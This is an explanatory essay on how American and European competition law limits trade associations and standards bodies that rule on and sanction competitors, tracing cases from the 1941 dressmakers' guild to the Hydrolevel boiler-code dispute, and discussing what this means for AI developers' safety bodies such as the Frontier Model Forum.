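# Antitrust limits on industry bodies that judge and sanction competitors' conduct

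## What an industry body does when it judges a member, and the law that applies

Competing firms often belong to the same trade association, standards organisation or professional body. These industry bodies write technical codes and codes of ethics, collect information and represent their trade to governments. Some also decide whether a member or product meets the code, and punish those that do not. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits how they may do this, because the people who decide often work for rivals of the firm they are judging. American courts have developed those limits since the 1940s in disputes over dresses, gas burners and dentists' X-rays, among other things, and the European Union has its own rules. In the past few years, lawyers have begun to argue over what the American and European rules mean for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

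### Four acts

Suppose a society of boiler makers publishes a safety code that requires every boiler to have a relief valve that opens before the steam reaches a certain pressure. This requirement is a rule. A small company called Marsh then brings out a valve that opens halfway at first and fully a few seconds later. A customer asks whether "opens" means "opens fully", and the society's valve committee gives its interpretation of the rule, which is that it does. The committee next examines Marsh's valve and declares that it does not meet the code. This finding of breach is one kind of ruling, though a ruling can also go in the firm's favour. Finally, the society prints the ruling in its journal and expels Marsh, and the other members agree to fit no more Marsh valves. Each of these consequences is a sanction, as a fine would be.

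The four can do quite different harm, though people tend to group them all under "self-regulation". A rule about opening pressure binds every valve maker. The reply about the word "opens" seems to be about general wording, but only one valve on the market depends on it. The ruling names a firm, and the sanction takes away that firm's trade. The society need not impose the sanction itself. A hospital manager who reads the journal and picks another valve has made an independent choice, while boiler makers who agree to drop Marsh have acted together. The example is invented but close to the facts of *Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982.

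The California Dental Association did all four things, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999). About three-quarters of the dentists practising in the state belonged to it. Its code of ethics forbade advertising that was false or misleading in any material respect. Its advisory opinions interpreted this to mean that a dentist who advertised "low fees" needed verifiable data to back the comparison, and that claims about quality were likely to mislead because nobody could measure them. Local dental societies checked applicants' advertisements and looked for violations among members. A member who still refused to comply after a hearing faced censure, suspension or expulsion. Any restraint on competition came from the association's interpretation of its ban on false advertising rather than the ban itself, which hardly anyone would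 object to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, objected that the way the association applied the ban kept dentists from telling patients true things about discounts and quality.

### Judges who may profit from the verdict

In the valve example, the committee's chair might work for the company that makes most of the one-step valves in use. If the committee rules against Marsh, the chair's employer keeps its customers. The chair may be sincere, and may also be right, since a valve that only half opens could be dangerous. But a boiler buyer cannot easily tell an honest ruling from one meant to protect the chair's employer, and Marsh loses its sales either way. Better judges are hard to find because most engineers who understand relief valves well enough to assess one work for firms that sell them.

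An industry body's non-profit status does not remove antitrust concerns. In the dental case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a non-profit working for profit-making members is as able as a business to compete unfairly and, at least through its members, has the same incentives to do so. The Court thought it might even have an advantage in "the screen of superficial disinterest".

Still, the FTC considers most of what trade associations do harmless or good for competition, and its guidance accepts reasonable ethical codes that protect the public. The agency challenges rules that restrict competition among members and serve no legitimate purpose. In *Unflattering resemblance* (2015), for example, the FTC describes a settlement in which an association of skating coaches gave up its broad ban on soliciting clients but kept the right to limit soliciting where a skater's safety might call for it,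 such as during a lesson.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the U.S. Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, or up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, prosecutors reserve these penalties for price-fixing, bid-rigging and similar conduct, and a civil suit is the greater risk for an industry body that issues a questionable ruling.

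Every contract restrains somebody, so courts read Section 1 as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides for itself to stop buying Marsh's valves does not violate it, however poor its reasons. An industry body is a less obvious case, because on paper it is one organisation, and one organisation cannot agree with itself. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) that if competitors with separate economic interests control an entity and use it to act together, its decisions can count as their joint action. The Court's examples included trade groups and professional organisations. Quoting an earlier judgment, it said that what matters is "the identity of the persons who act, rather than the label of their hats". The FTC likewise warns associations that it will view rules restricting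 members as joint decisions by otherwise independent competitors, and that there are no special antitrust rules for associations.

A plaintiff can show an agreement fairly easily when employees of rival firms vote on a ruling, but presumably has more to prove when salaried staff or outside experts with nothing to gain decide alone.

Once there is an agreement, a court must decide whether it is unreasonable and how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, the court barely examines the agreement. According to the FTC, price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets are so inherently harmful to consumers that they are always illegal. Defendants cannot justify them by arguing that their prices were fair or their motives good.

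Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which the U.S. Supreme Court treated as the presumptive test in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021). The plaintiff first has to show real harm to competition, usually with evidence about the defendants' market power. Marsh might show that the society's members build nine out of ten boilers and that valve prices rose after the ruling. The defendants may then argue that the agreement has benefits. The society might answer that buyers cannot test valves themselves and will pay more for boilers they can trust. The plaintiff may reply that a substantially less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. Marsh might argue that an independent laboratory could have done the testing.

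Only benefits to competition count. In *Alston*, the association that runs American college sport argued that it deserved gentler treatment because its member schools were pursuing education, a non-commercial aim. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, saying that arguments for a special exemption belong before Congress. The boiler society therefore can't rely on the valve's danger alone. It has to argue that its judgment helps competition, for example because buyers choose better when they know which valves fail.

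The "quick look" is an abbreviated version of the rule of reason that falls between the two tests. A court may skip the detailed study of the market when an observer with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in the dental case, could see that the arrangement would hurt customers. The defendants must then justify the arrangement immediately. The Court held that the dental advertising rules did not qualify for a quick look. Patients find it hard to check what dentists tell them, so limits on advertising might have helped competition, and the lower court should have looked harder before condemning them. Boiler buyers similarly know less than boiler makers, so a safety ruling has a decent chance of getting a full rule-of-reason review.

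Leslie (2022), in *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval*, warns that *Alston* gave defendants a quick look of their own, one that clears an agreement without a trial. The Court cautioned in the dental case, though, that its categories are less fixed than their names suggest.

A group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm, is one of the two kinds of agreement that matter most when an industry body acts on a ruling. The FTC explains that any company may refuse on its own to do business with a supplier, but competitors who agree to refuse together may be breaking the law, especially if the group has market power. That would apply to the boiler makers who agreed to drop Marsh. American courts have differed over time on whether a boycott that enforces a safety code or a code of ethics is illegal under the per se rule.

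An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to make, develop or release less. If the society's members all promised to sell no two-step valves until the committee had finished studying them, they would be restricting output even though they had punished nobody. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule, and sees a considerable risk that they would do the same to AI developers that contract with one another to pause work on dangerous models. A developer that pauses by its own decision runs little risk, because it has no agreement, express or tacit, with its competitors. Not every limit on what members may do restricts output. A lower court had described the dentists' advertising rules as a kind of output limitation, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied that the relevant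 output was dental care, which a limit on advertisements does not obviously reduce.

The Department of Justice, the FTC and state attorneys general can all bring civil cases. So can a firm that the industry body rules against, and Felstead cites the FTC's statement that businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits. They have good reason to sue, because under the section of the U.S. Code on *Suits by persons injured* (2024), a plaintiff who proves injury to business or property recovers three times the loss (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. If Marsh proves that the boycott cost it $4 million, it collects $12 million plus those costs and fees. A friendly administration's promise not to sue the boiler society would not prevent Marsh from suing.

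### Article 101

The European Union regulates much of the same conduct under different rules. Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) prohibits agreements between undertakings (people or firms engaged in commercial activity), decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices (coordination that falls short of an agreement). The prohibition applies where these may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. The treaty's examples include agreements that limit or control production, investment or "technical development", and a safety rule that holds back a new product could fit that description.

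Because the treaty mentions associations, the American question of whether one organisation can agree with itself largely disappears. An advocate general of the EU's Court of Justice, whose definition the Freie Universität Berlin reproduces, described an association of undertakings as one whose members are of the same general type and which represents and defends their common interests in dealings with everyone else. According to *Article 101 TFEU*, a chapter in the student textbook Concentrate EU Law, a professional body makes a "decision" in the treaty's sense if it expresses its members' intention to carry on their business in a particular way. The boiler society's code would be a decision by an association of undertakings, and a ruling on Marsh's valve by a committee of boiler makers very probably would be too.

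"Object" and "effect" are alternatives. A by-object restriction is conduct so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Price fixing is the standard example. For a by-effect restriction, the competition authority or the claimant must show that the conduct harmed competition, or was likely to, compared with how the market would have worked without it. The division resembles the American one between the per se rule and the rule of reason, but a by-object restriction can in principle be exempted, while a defendant cannot justify conduct that falls under the per se rule.

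*Prohibition of Restrictive Agreements and Exemptions* (Ellger, 2012) explains the prohibition in Article 101, its legal consequences and the exemption from it. Prohibited agreements and decisions are automatically void, so Marsh could ask a court to disregard its expulsion. To use the exemption, in Article 101(3), a party must prove that four conditions are met. The restriction must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable to that benefit, and it must not allow the firms to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. EU judges have also developed the *Wouters* test, which lets some association rules stand if they serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. At least in form, European law therefore allows safety to count as an aim in its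 own right, while the American rule of reason does not.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit that leading AI developers set up in 2023. They fund it and oversee it through a board of their own representatives. Felstead listed its members in 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says it identifies best practices, advances the science of AI safety and helps its members and others share information, mainly about severe dangers such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The large developers publish safety frameworks, in which each explains how it will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each developer writes its own framework and, for the most part, interprets it too. The Forum does not rule on whether members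 have kept to their frameworks, and it does not sanction those that fail to. Would American and European competition law allow it to do so, and does it refrain because it fears that law?

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty can deter developers even from cooperation that would probably survive in court. Some of the same companies nevertheless seem ready to go further than the Forum has. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing ahead with a safety standards body that they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reported model is FINRA, the private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and disciplines those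 who break them. FINRA does this under the supervision of a federal agency, whereas the three companies plan to do without government oversight. At the end of September, six developers signed commitments at the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this left the United States with self-regulation.

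## 1941–1973: US courts strike down tribunals run by competitors

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America had several tribunals for judging its members, whereas the Forum has none. The 1941 judgment against the Guild's tribunals shaped how American courts treated industry bodies over the next three decades.

### The dressmakers' tribunals

In the early 1930s, American makers of medium- and high-priced dresses complained that once a new design went on sale, other manufacturers copied it and usually charged less. The makers of the original designs had no patents or copyrights to sue on. In 1932 they formed the Guild to stop what they called "style piracy" on their own.

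Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the scheme in *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1940). Members registered their designs with the Guild, and a "Piracy Committee" decided which were original. The Guild paid shoppers to visit stores around the country and report copies. A retailer who stocked a copy had to stop selling it or lose its supply of every kind of dress from every Guild member. About 12,000 retailers signed an agreement to accept the committee's decisions, return copied dresses to the seller and guarantee to customers that nothing they sold was a copy.

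The U.S. Supreme Court (1941) noted that more than half of those retailers signed only because the Guild's members threatened not to supply them otherwise. The Guild listed cooperating stores on white cards and the others on red cards, and sent both sets to the manufacturers. It audited its members' books to check whether anyone was selling to a red-carded store. It imposed one fine of $1,500 and warned members that a future violation would cost $5,000. Trial and appellate tribunals decided whether a garment was a copy. Some textile makers also joined in, and sold cloth only to dressmakers who sold only to cooperating stores.

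Most retailers could not do without the Guild members' garments. In 1936 its 176 manufacturers had over 60% of the market for women's garments with a wholesale price of at least $10.75. Counting everything from $6.75 upwards, their share was over 38%. The Guild admitted to lower shares for 1935, 42% of dresses above $10.75 and 10% in the price band below. Hand used the Guild's figures because he thought the result would be the same with either set.

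The Federal Trade Commission ordered the Guild to stop and refused to hear most of its evidence that copying was ruining the trade and that the boycott had helped manufacturers, workers, retailers and customers. The courts therefore had to decide whether such evidence could matter even if it was all true. Hand assumed that the Guild could prove everything, including that some copyists had obtained designs through bribery and burglary, but still ruled against it. He reasoned that once a designer offers a dress for general sale, anyone may copy it, so the Guild was shutting copyists out of a market that they had as much right to enter as its members.

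Hand conceded that dress prices might not rise, since the members still competed with one another and might have had the capacity to replace the missing copies. But he worried that a group that had driven out its rivals would control the supply, leaving customers with no protection if it later decided to use that control. He wrote a narrow exception into the order, allowing members to jointly refuse to deal with a retailer who knowingly bought dresses copied from stolen, unpublished designs. Another federal appeals court had sided with the Guild in 1937, in a suit brought by the retailer Filene's, and the Supreme Court took the case because the two courts' decisions conflicted.

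In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and the Commission's decision to exclude the evidence. The Guild pointed out that nobody had accused it of fixing prices, limiting production or lowering quality. The Court answered that the Sherman Act covers more than those practices, and that a combination may break the law even if prices fall. It objected to the Guild's purpose of destroying a rival way of making and selling dresses, and to its power and use of coercion.

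The Court also objected to the Guild's tribunals. In a passage that The IPKat's *When fashion sought to protect itself through private collective action* (2018) reproduces, it called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" with "extrajudicial tribunals for determination and punishment of violations", and said that it trespassed on the power of Congress. The Guild had argued that copying was a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. The Court replied that even if every state agreed, manufacturers could not combine to suppress copying by restraining interstate trade. A designer with a good claim could sue the copyist, but even if copying was wrong, designers could not set up their own committee to punish competitors for it.

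It is hard to know how much the passage about tribunals would matter on its own, because the Guild also ran a boycott and did several other things that had little to do with copying. It regulated members' discounts, helped set the days for special sales and barred members from taking part in retail advertising. All this would have made a court suspicious of the Guild even without the Piracy Committee. But neither court counted the Guild's offer of an appeal in its favor.

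### A gas burner without a seal

The Guild openly wanted to eliminate its rivals' products. The American Gas Association was a harder case because it said it only wanted to keep customers safe. Its laboratories tested gas burners for safety, usefulness and durability, and it gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, of Lombard, Illinois, twice submitted a ceramic burner for heating houses but did not get the seal. It then sued the association and ten of its members for treble damages, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961).

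Six of the ten members made gas burners. The others were two pipeline companies and two utilities that distributed gas in northern Illinois. According to Radiant, the association's tests were not based on "objective standards", and members who competed with Radiant influenced the results. Radiant said its burner was safer and more efficient than burners with the seal, and just as durable. Its most damaging allegation was that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners the association had not approved, which would leave householders with no reason to buy them.

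The lower courts dismissed the suit before trial. The appeals court in Chicago saw no boycott in the facts Radiant alleged, so it thought Radiant had to show harm to the public. Radiant had not claimed that people were buying noticeably fewer burners or that they had lost a product better than all the others.

The Supreme Court reversed in a short, unsigned opinion (*United States Reports, Volume 364*, 1961). It relied on *Klor's* (1959), which had condemned an agreement between a large appliance store and its suppliers to force out a small shop. The Court said that a joint refusal to supply gas is a kind of restraint that Congress has already judged harmful, so a court need not ask whether the public suffered in the particular case. It also held that Radiant's claim did not depend on its size, even though it was one small manufacturer whose disappearance would make little difference to the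 economy.

Because the Court was ruling on a complaint, it had to accept Radiant's allegations as true, and it sent the case back for the lower courts to determine whether they were. It therefore did not decide whether the association's engineers were biased or whether the burner deserved its seal.

The Court repeated the allegation that the testers were biased when it set out the facts, but hardly used it. It based its reasoning on the utilities' refusal to supply gas for Radiant's burners, which would have kept them out of people's homes, in the Court's words, "whatever may be their virtues". An association worried about liability could find this somewhat reassuring, because a company without a seal can still try to persuade customers that it does not need one. But if the joint refusal was the violation, honest tests might not have saved the utilities. The Court did not have to decide whether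 two gas companies may agree not to supply a burner that the laboratory has found to leak carbon monoxide, because Radiant said its burner was safer than the approved ones.

### The dealer whose telephone lines went dead

Harold Silver started a securities firm in Dallas in 1955, trading mainly in municipal bonds, and a second firm in 1958 to trade company shares outside the exchanges. Neither firm belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. Both depended on private telephone wires to larger firms, because a dealer who hears prices late loses business. The second firm had wires to ten Exchange members. The Exchange required its members to get approval for such wires, and in the summer of 1958 it temporarily approved Silver's.

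On 12 February 1959 the Exchange's Department of Member Firms reversed its position and told the members to disconnect the wires. The rules obliged them to comply, and by early March the wires and Silver's stock ticker were gone. Nobody had warned Silver. He telephoned, wrote letters and travelled to New York to ask why, but Exchange officials repeatedly told him that their policy was not to give reasons. By his account, one of the two firms soon stopped operating and the other survived on a much smaller scale. Silver died before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* in 1963.

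The Court had no doubt that in an ordinary industry the Exchange's conduct would have been illegal per se. The Exchange and its members had together deprived a dealer of a service he needed to compete, which was a group boycott. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required stock exchanges to police their own members. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission before he became a justice, had described the plan as one in which the exchanges would lead and the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Exchange argued that it could hardly be liable for doing what Congress had told it to do, and the appeals court had agreed.

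The Supreme Court accepted part of that argument. It thought the rule about wires was proper, since an unreliable outside dealer could cheat a member firm or its customers and damage confidence in the whole market. It also thought the trial judge, who had ruled for Silver, was wrong to say that an exchange had no authority to regulate its members' contacts with outsiders. But the power to make a rule did not exempt every use of it from the antitrust laws. The 1934 Act contained no such exemption, and courts are reluctant to infer one.

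The Court also noted that the Commission could ask an exchange to change its rules but could not review what the exchange did to a particular firm. If the antitrust courts stayed out, nobody would check whether an exchange had used a sensible rule to injure a competitor for no good reason. The Court therefore decided to judge the Exchange under the rule of reason, which left the Exchange "breathing space" to carry out its duties, and to excuse a restraint that the duty of self-regulation justified.

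The Exchange's defence failed at this last step on procedural grounds. Silver had asked promptly and repeatedly what he was accused of, and the Exchange had neither told him nor given him a hearing. It therefore could not claim that it had been regulating in the way the 1934 Act intended, and without that justification its conduct was a boycott. The Court did not need to find that Silver was an honest dealer.

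### Five golfers judge a sixth

*Silver* led other industry bodies to think a fair hearing might protect them too. The Ladies Professional Golf Association (LPGA) tried this argument in *Blalock v. Ladies Professional Golf Association* (1973), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia.

Jane Blalock was the leading money-earner on the women's golf tour, according to Sports Illustrated's *Keeping a Close Eye on the Ball* (1972). In May 1972 the LPGA's tournament director sent four observers to watch her during the second round at Louisville, and they reported that she had illegally moved her ball. The LPGA's executive board consisted of five professional golfers who regularly played against her for prize money. On 20 May the board disqualified her from the tournament, fined her $500 and put her on probation for the rest of the season. She learned of this six days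 later, when the board summoned her.

The board met again on 28 May without Blalock. Two members said she had made remarks at the earlier meeting that they took as admissions. Two more of her competitors attended, and one of them recommended on behalf of the tournament committee that the board suspend her. The three board members present voted to suspend her for a year. A fourth voted the same way by telephone after someone explained the case to her, and nobody could reach the fifth. By 30 May all five had agreed to the suspension. That day the full board talked with Blalock at length and then told her that she was suspended until the end of May 1973.

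Suspension from the LPGA was close to a ban from professional golf, because its by-laws forbade members to compete for prize money in events it had neither co-sponsored nor approved. Blalock's suspension also gave the five players who judged her a better chance of winning the prize money she would have won.

The District Court held Blalock's suspension illegal per se without considering whether she had cheated. It started from *McQuade*, a 1972 decision of its own appeals court, which had sorted the earlier boycott cases into three kinds. In the first, dealers combined to shut out direct competitors. In the second, which included *Klor's*, a dealer got its suppliers to shut out a competitor. In the third, of which the dressmakers' case was the leading example, a group used a boycott to force its victims to change how they traded. *McQuade* concluded that joint refusals to deal were illegal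 per se only if they excluded or coerced somebody, and the District Court thought that the suspension plainly excluded Blalock. It added that the board's members stood to gain from the suspension and that the board had acted with "completely unfettered, subjective discretion", as shown by its move from probation to suspension without hearing from her.

The LPGA defended this as legitimate self-regulation, citing *Silver*. In that case, the Supreme Court had written that the Exchange broke the law "absent any justification derived from the policy of another statute or otherwise". Two federal trial courts, in New York in 1970 and in California in 1971, had read "or otherwise" to mean that a private body with no statute behind it might escape the per se rule if it gave notice and a hearing. The Georgia court disagreed. It reasoned that Congress had told stock exchanges, but not golfers, to regulate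 themselves, and that a private association's by-laws could not set aside a federal statute. It quoted the dressmakers' case on extra-judicial tribunals and said that the LPGA had done exactly what that case forbade.

The court then had to explain two earlier cases that sports bodies had won. In one, the president of the National Basketball Association had suspended a player, Jack Molinas, under a rule against gambling, and the court stressed that the president was not one of Molinas's competitors. In the other, the men's golf association had taken away a player's right to enter tournaments. Nearly all the members of its committee were non-competitors, the committee had applied fixed standards almost mechanically, and the player could still have entered tournaments if he had taken a job as a teaching professional at a club.

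These distinctions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, because under the per se rule it should not matter much who voted or how carefully. The court seems to have thought that who the judges were and how much discretion they had helped to show whether there was a boycott of the forbidden kind at all. That view is reasonable, but it brings back some of the questions that the per se rule is meant to avoid. The judgment was also limited, since it came from a single trial court and held only that the year's suspension was illegal, leaving the fine and the probation alone.

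### Advising an association in 1973

In 1973, a lawyer whose client wanted to discipline a member would have worried first about the sanction. In each of these cases, competitors or their trading partners had acted together to deny someone something, whether dresses for retailers, gas for Radiant, wire connections for Silver or tournaments for Blalock. None of the courts condemned a safety code or a code of conduct merely for existing. A cautious lawyer would have advised the client to write the rule, perhaps publish the finding, and let each member and customer decide independently how to respond. That advice was partly guesswork, because no court in these cases had to decide whether a false or biased finding was illegal by itself.

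An industry body also could not rely on being right about the conduct it punished. The Guild never got to prove that copying was harmful, nor the LPGA that Blalock had moved her ball. Arguing that one small firm's troubles made no difference to the market would not have helped much either, because the Supreme Court had rejected that argument in Radiant's case.

Procedure was harder to advise on. *Silver* made a hearing look essential, yet the Guild had offered trials and appeals and still lost. The two cases are consistent if the difference is that the stock exchange had a statute to justify its restraints and the Guild had none. On that reading, a hearing could help a body that Congress had told to regulate but might do nothing for a purely private one. Trial courts in New York and California leaned toward the view that a hearing could help private bodies too, so a lawyer there could have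 been more hopeful than one in Atlanta. Most lawyers would presumably have recommended a hearing anyway, with no rivals on the panel and standards that left it little discretion.

They might have overstated how strict the law was. Hand had written in 1940 that a boycott was unlawful on its face but open to justification, and *McQuade* had reserved the per se rule for agreements that excluded or coerced. The IPKat notes that the hard line against collective action eventually softened. For industry bodies, the main change came in 1985, when the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that expelling a member is not always illegal per se and that the lack of a hearing does not by itself violate antitrust law. The objection to powerful competitors jointly cutting off a rival remained, so the advice about sanctions held up better than the advice about hearings.

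## 1978–1982: Safety fails as a defence and a standards body pays for a false ruling

The dressmakers and the golfers had argued that the people they punished deserved it. The National Society of Professional Engineers went further and argued that price competition among engineers would make the things they designed dangerous. It asked the courts to consider that danger before condemning its code of ethics. The US Supreme Court refused in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Four years later the Court held another engineering society liable for a letter that misapplied a safety code to a competitor's product.

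### The engineers' ban on bids

About 12,000 of the Society's 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who sold their services to governments, businesses and private clients. In July 1964 the Society adopted a clause that forbade them to bid against one another. An engineer could not give a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, negotiate a fee with that engineer alone, and start again with another if they could not agree. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and withdraw if that failed.

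The federal government sued in 1972, challenging the rule itself rather than any ruling under it. The Society said it had never enforced the ban, but the trial judge found that it had policed its members by communicating with them and with prospective clients.

The Society admitted the main facts but argued that the ban kept the public safe. It said that an efficient design takes a lot of testing and calculation while a wasteful one is quick to produce, so an engineer who had won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on the design work. The client would save a little on the fee but pay more for the building, and if contracts always went to the lowest bidder, some buildings would be unsafe.

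The Society had made some exceptions to its ban on competitive bidding. Until 1968, its "When-in-Rome" clause let members bid for work abroad where local law or practice required it, and from 1972 it allowed price quotations for some research and development. The Supreme Court mentioned these exceptions in footnotes but took no position on whether bidding led to bad engineering. The trial judge had considered that question irrelevant and made no finding on it, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have examined it.

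The Court said no, because only effects on competition count under the rule of reason. It illustrated this with an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area the bakery had served. The promise kept a competitor out of the neighbourhood, but such promises also made bakeries easier to sell, since a buyer would pay less if the seller could open another across the street.

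The Society claimed no such benefit for the engineering market, arguing instead that engineers would do worse work if they had to charge less. The Court pointed out that the ban could prevent this only by keeping fees up, so the Society's defence admitted that the ban restrained price competition. The Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had assumed that customers who can choose freely among sellers will get better and safer goods as well as cheaper ones. That might sometimes be wrong, but courts could not reopen the question. The Court also rejected an exception for work that can kill people if done badly, because the same is true of making cars, drugs and aircraft parts, and it thought that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act.

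Five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal, but mainly because it was far too broad. The ban stopped a client from comparing prices even after giving every engineer complete information about the project. Blackmun wanted to leave open the possibility that courts could consider benefits other than competition in future cases. For example, a medical association that sets minimum standards for certification may reduce the number of doctors, but he thought such a rule could still matter to the proper ordering of a profession.

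The majority's view has lasted. *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), a retrospective by two lawyers published by NSPE, notes that the Supreme Court relied on the decision again in *Alston* in 2021. Lawyers also invoke it in arguments about safety agreements among AI developers. The retrospective overstates the opinion by describing it as a per se condemnation. The Court said that it needed no elaborate study of the industry to see the harm, but it still considered the Society's justification under the rule of reason. The distinction hardly matters for a safety argument, which fails under either approach.

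### What the engineers could still do

Under the decision, the boiler makers in the earlier example could not agree not to sell cheap valves, even if they could prove that a price war would lead to explosions. Each company could still refuse on its own to sell them, just as an individual engineer could decline to quote a price before understanding the job. The companies could also ask Congress for an exemption. Congress had already told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society wanted, and the government accepted that the Society could go on lobbying.

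The US Supreme Court also left room for collective rules. It said that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition among professionals, and that deception is a proper subject for a code of ethics. If the Society wanted a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids, it could ask the trial court to modify the injunction. In a footnote, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld some limits on product marketing that were reasonably connected to protecting the public and did not harm competition.

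The boiler society could therefore still argue that its rulings help buyers choose. For an industry body that rules against a product, that is a stronger defence than saying the public needed protection from a cheap competitor.

The injunction barred the Society from adopting any official opinion, policy statement or guideline that even implied that competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Burger agreed that the ban on bidding was illegal, but thought the Society had a constitutional right to keep calling bidding unethical in its published standards. The Society deleted the clause from its code.

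### The letter about fuel cutoffs

A ruling that informs buyers helps competition only if it is honest. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a dishonest one, and the litigation reached the Supreme Court as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

ASME had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards, written largely by volunteers from industry and government. Its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code had about 18,000 pages. ASME could not force anyone to follow the code, but 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted it, so a manufacturer whose product failed it would have trouble selling the product there.

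If the water in a heating boiler drops too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. Paragraph HG-605 of the code therefore required a device that would cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which operators use to read the water level. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Its device was a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch.

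In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began to sell a different device, a fixed probe in the side of the boiler that cut off the fuel when the water dropped below it. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so a plain probe would have kept cutting off the fuel when there was still plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to prevent this.

In early 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to the probe. One of M&M's vice presidents, John James, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the part of the code on heating boilers. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford, a boiler insurance company. The conglomerate ITT had a controlling interest in Hartford and bought M&M within the year.

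In March, James and other M&M officials met Hardin for dinner at a Chicago hotel. According to the transcript of the oral argument in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), ASME's own lawyer, Harold Tyler, told the justices that the group discussed how to get an answer from ASME that would help M&M compete unfairly against Hydrolevel.

James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy HG-605, and worded it so that the answer would be no. Another M&M vice president signed it. The letter went to W. Bradford Hoyt, a full-time ASME employee and the secretary of the main boiler committee, who followed the usual routine and passed it to Hardin as chairman of the subcommittee. ASME's procedures allowed Hardin to reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication",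 and he did so. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's letterhead on 29 April 1971. Tyler conceded that both the letter and the reply were "loaded". Hardin also sent copies of the reply to the chairman and vice chairman of the main committee, but the Court saw no sign that they had read it carefully.

Hardin replied that the cutoff must work "immediately and positively" when the water reached the lowest visible part of the glass. With a time delay, he wrote, nobody could be sure that the water would not fall to a dangerous level first. The appeals court later pointed out that this did not follow, because a cutoff with a delay of a few seconds can still stop the fuel in time if its probe is set a little higher.

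Hardin had interpreted an existing paragraph of the code without changing its text. (The Court did not deal with companies that rigged a vote on a code's text until 1988, in *Allied Tube*.) His answer named neither Hydrolevel nor its probe, but the time delay distinguished Hydrolevel's device from M&M's, so an apparently general interpretation worked as a ruling against one product. On M&M's instructions, its salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's cutoff failed the ASME code.

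### A late correction and a lawsuit

Hydrolevel heard about the letter several months later from a former customer. In March 1972 its president demanded that ASME send a correction to everyone who might have received the letter. Hoyt put the complaint before the subcommittee, which James now chaired. On 4 May the subcommittee voted to confirm the first part of Hardin's reply, and James reported this to the main committee the next day.

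The committee wrote to Hydrolevel on 9 June. It "confirmed the intent" of the original letter, but also explained that the code was not meant to prohibit time delays. At James's suggestion, it ended with a warning that any delay must run out before the water dropped below the visible part of the glass. The letter gave Hydrolevel most of what it needed, but it took patience to understand, and customers continued to resist the product.

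In July 1974 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties, and ASME opened an investigation. Its Professional Practice Committee concluded that all ASME officials had acted properly, but it never discovered that James had helped with the original letter. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee.

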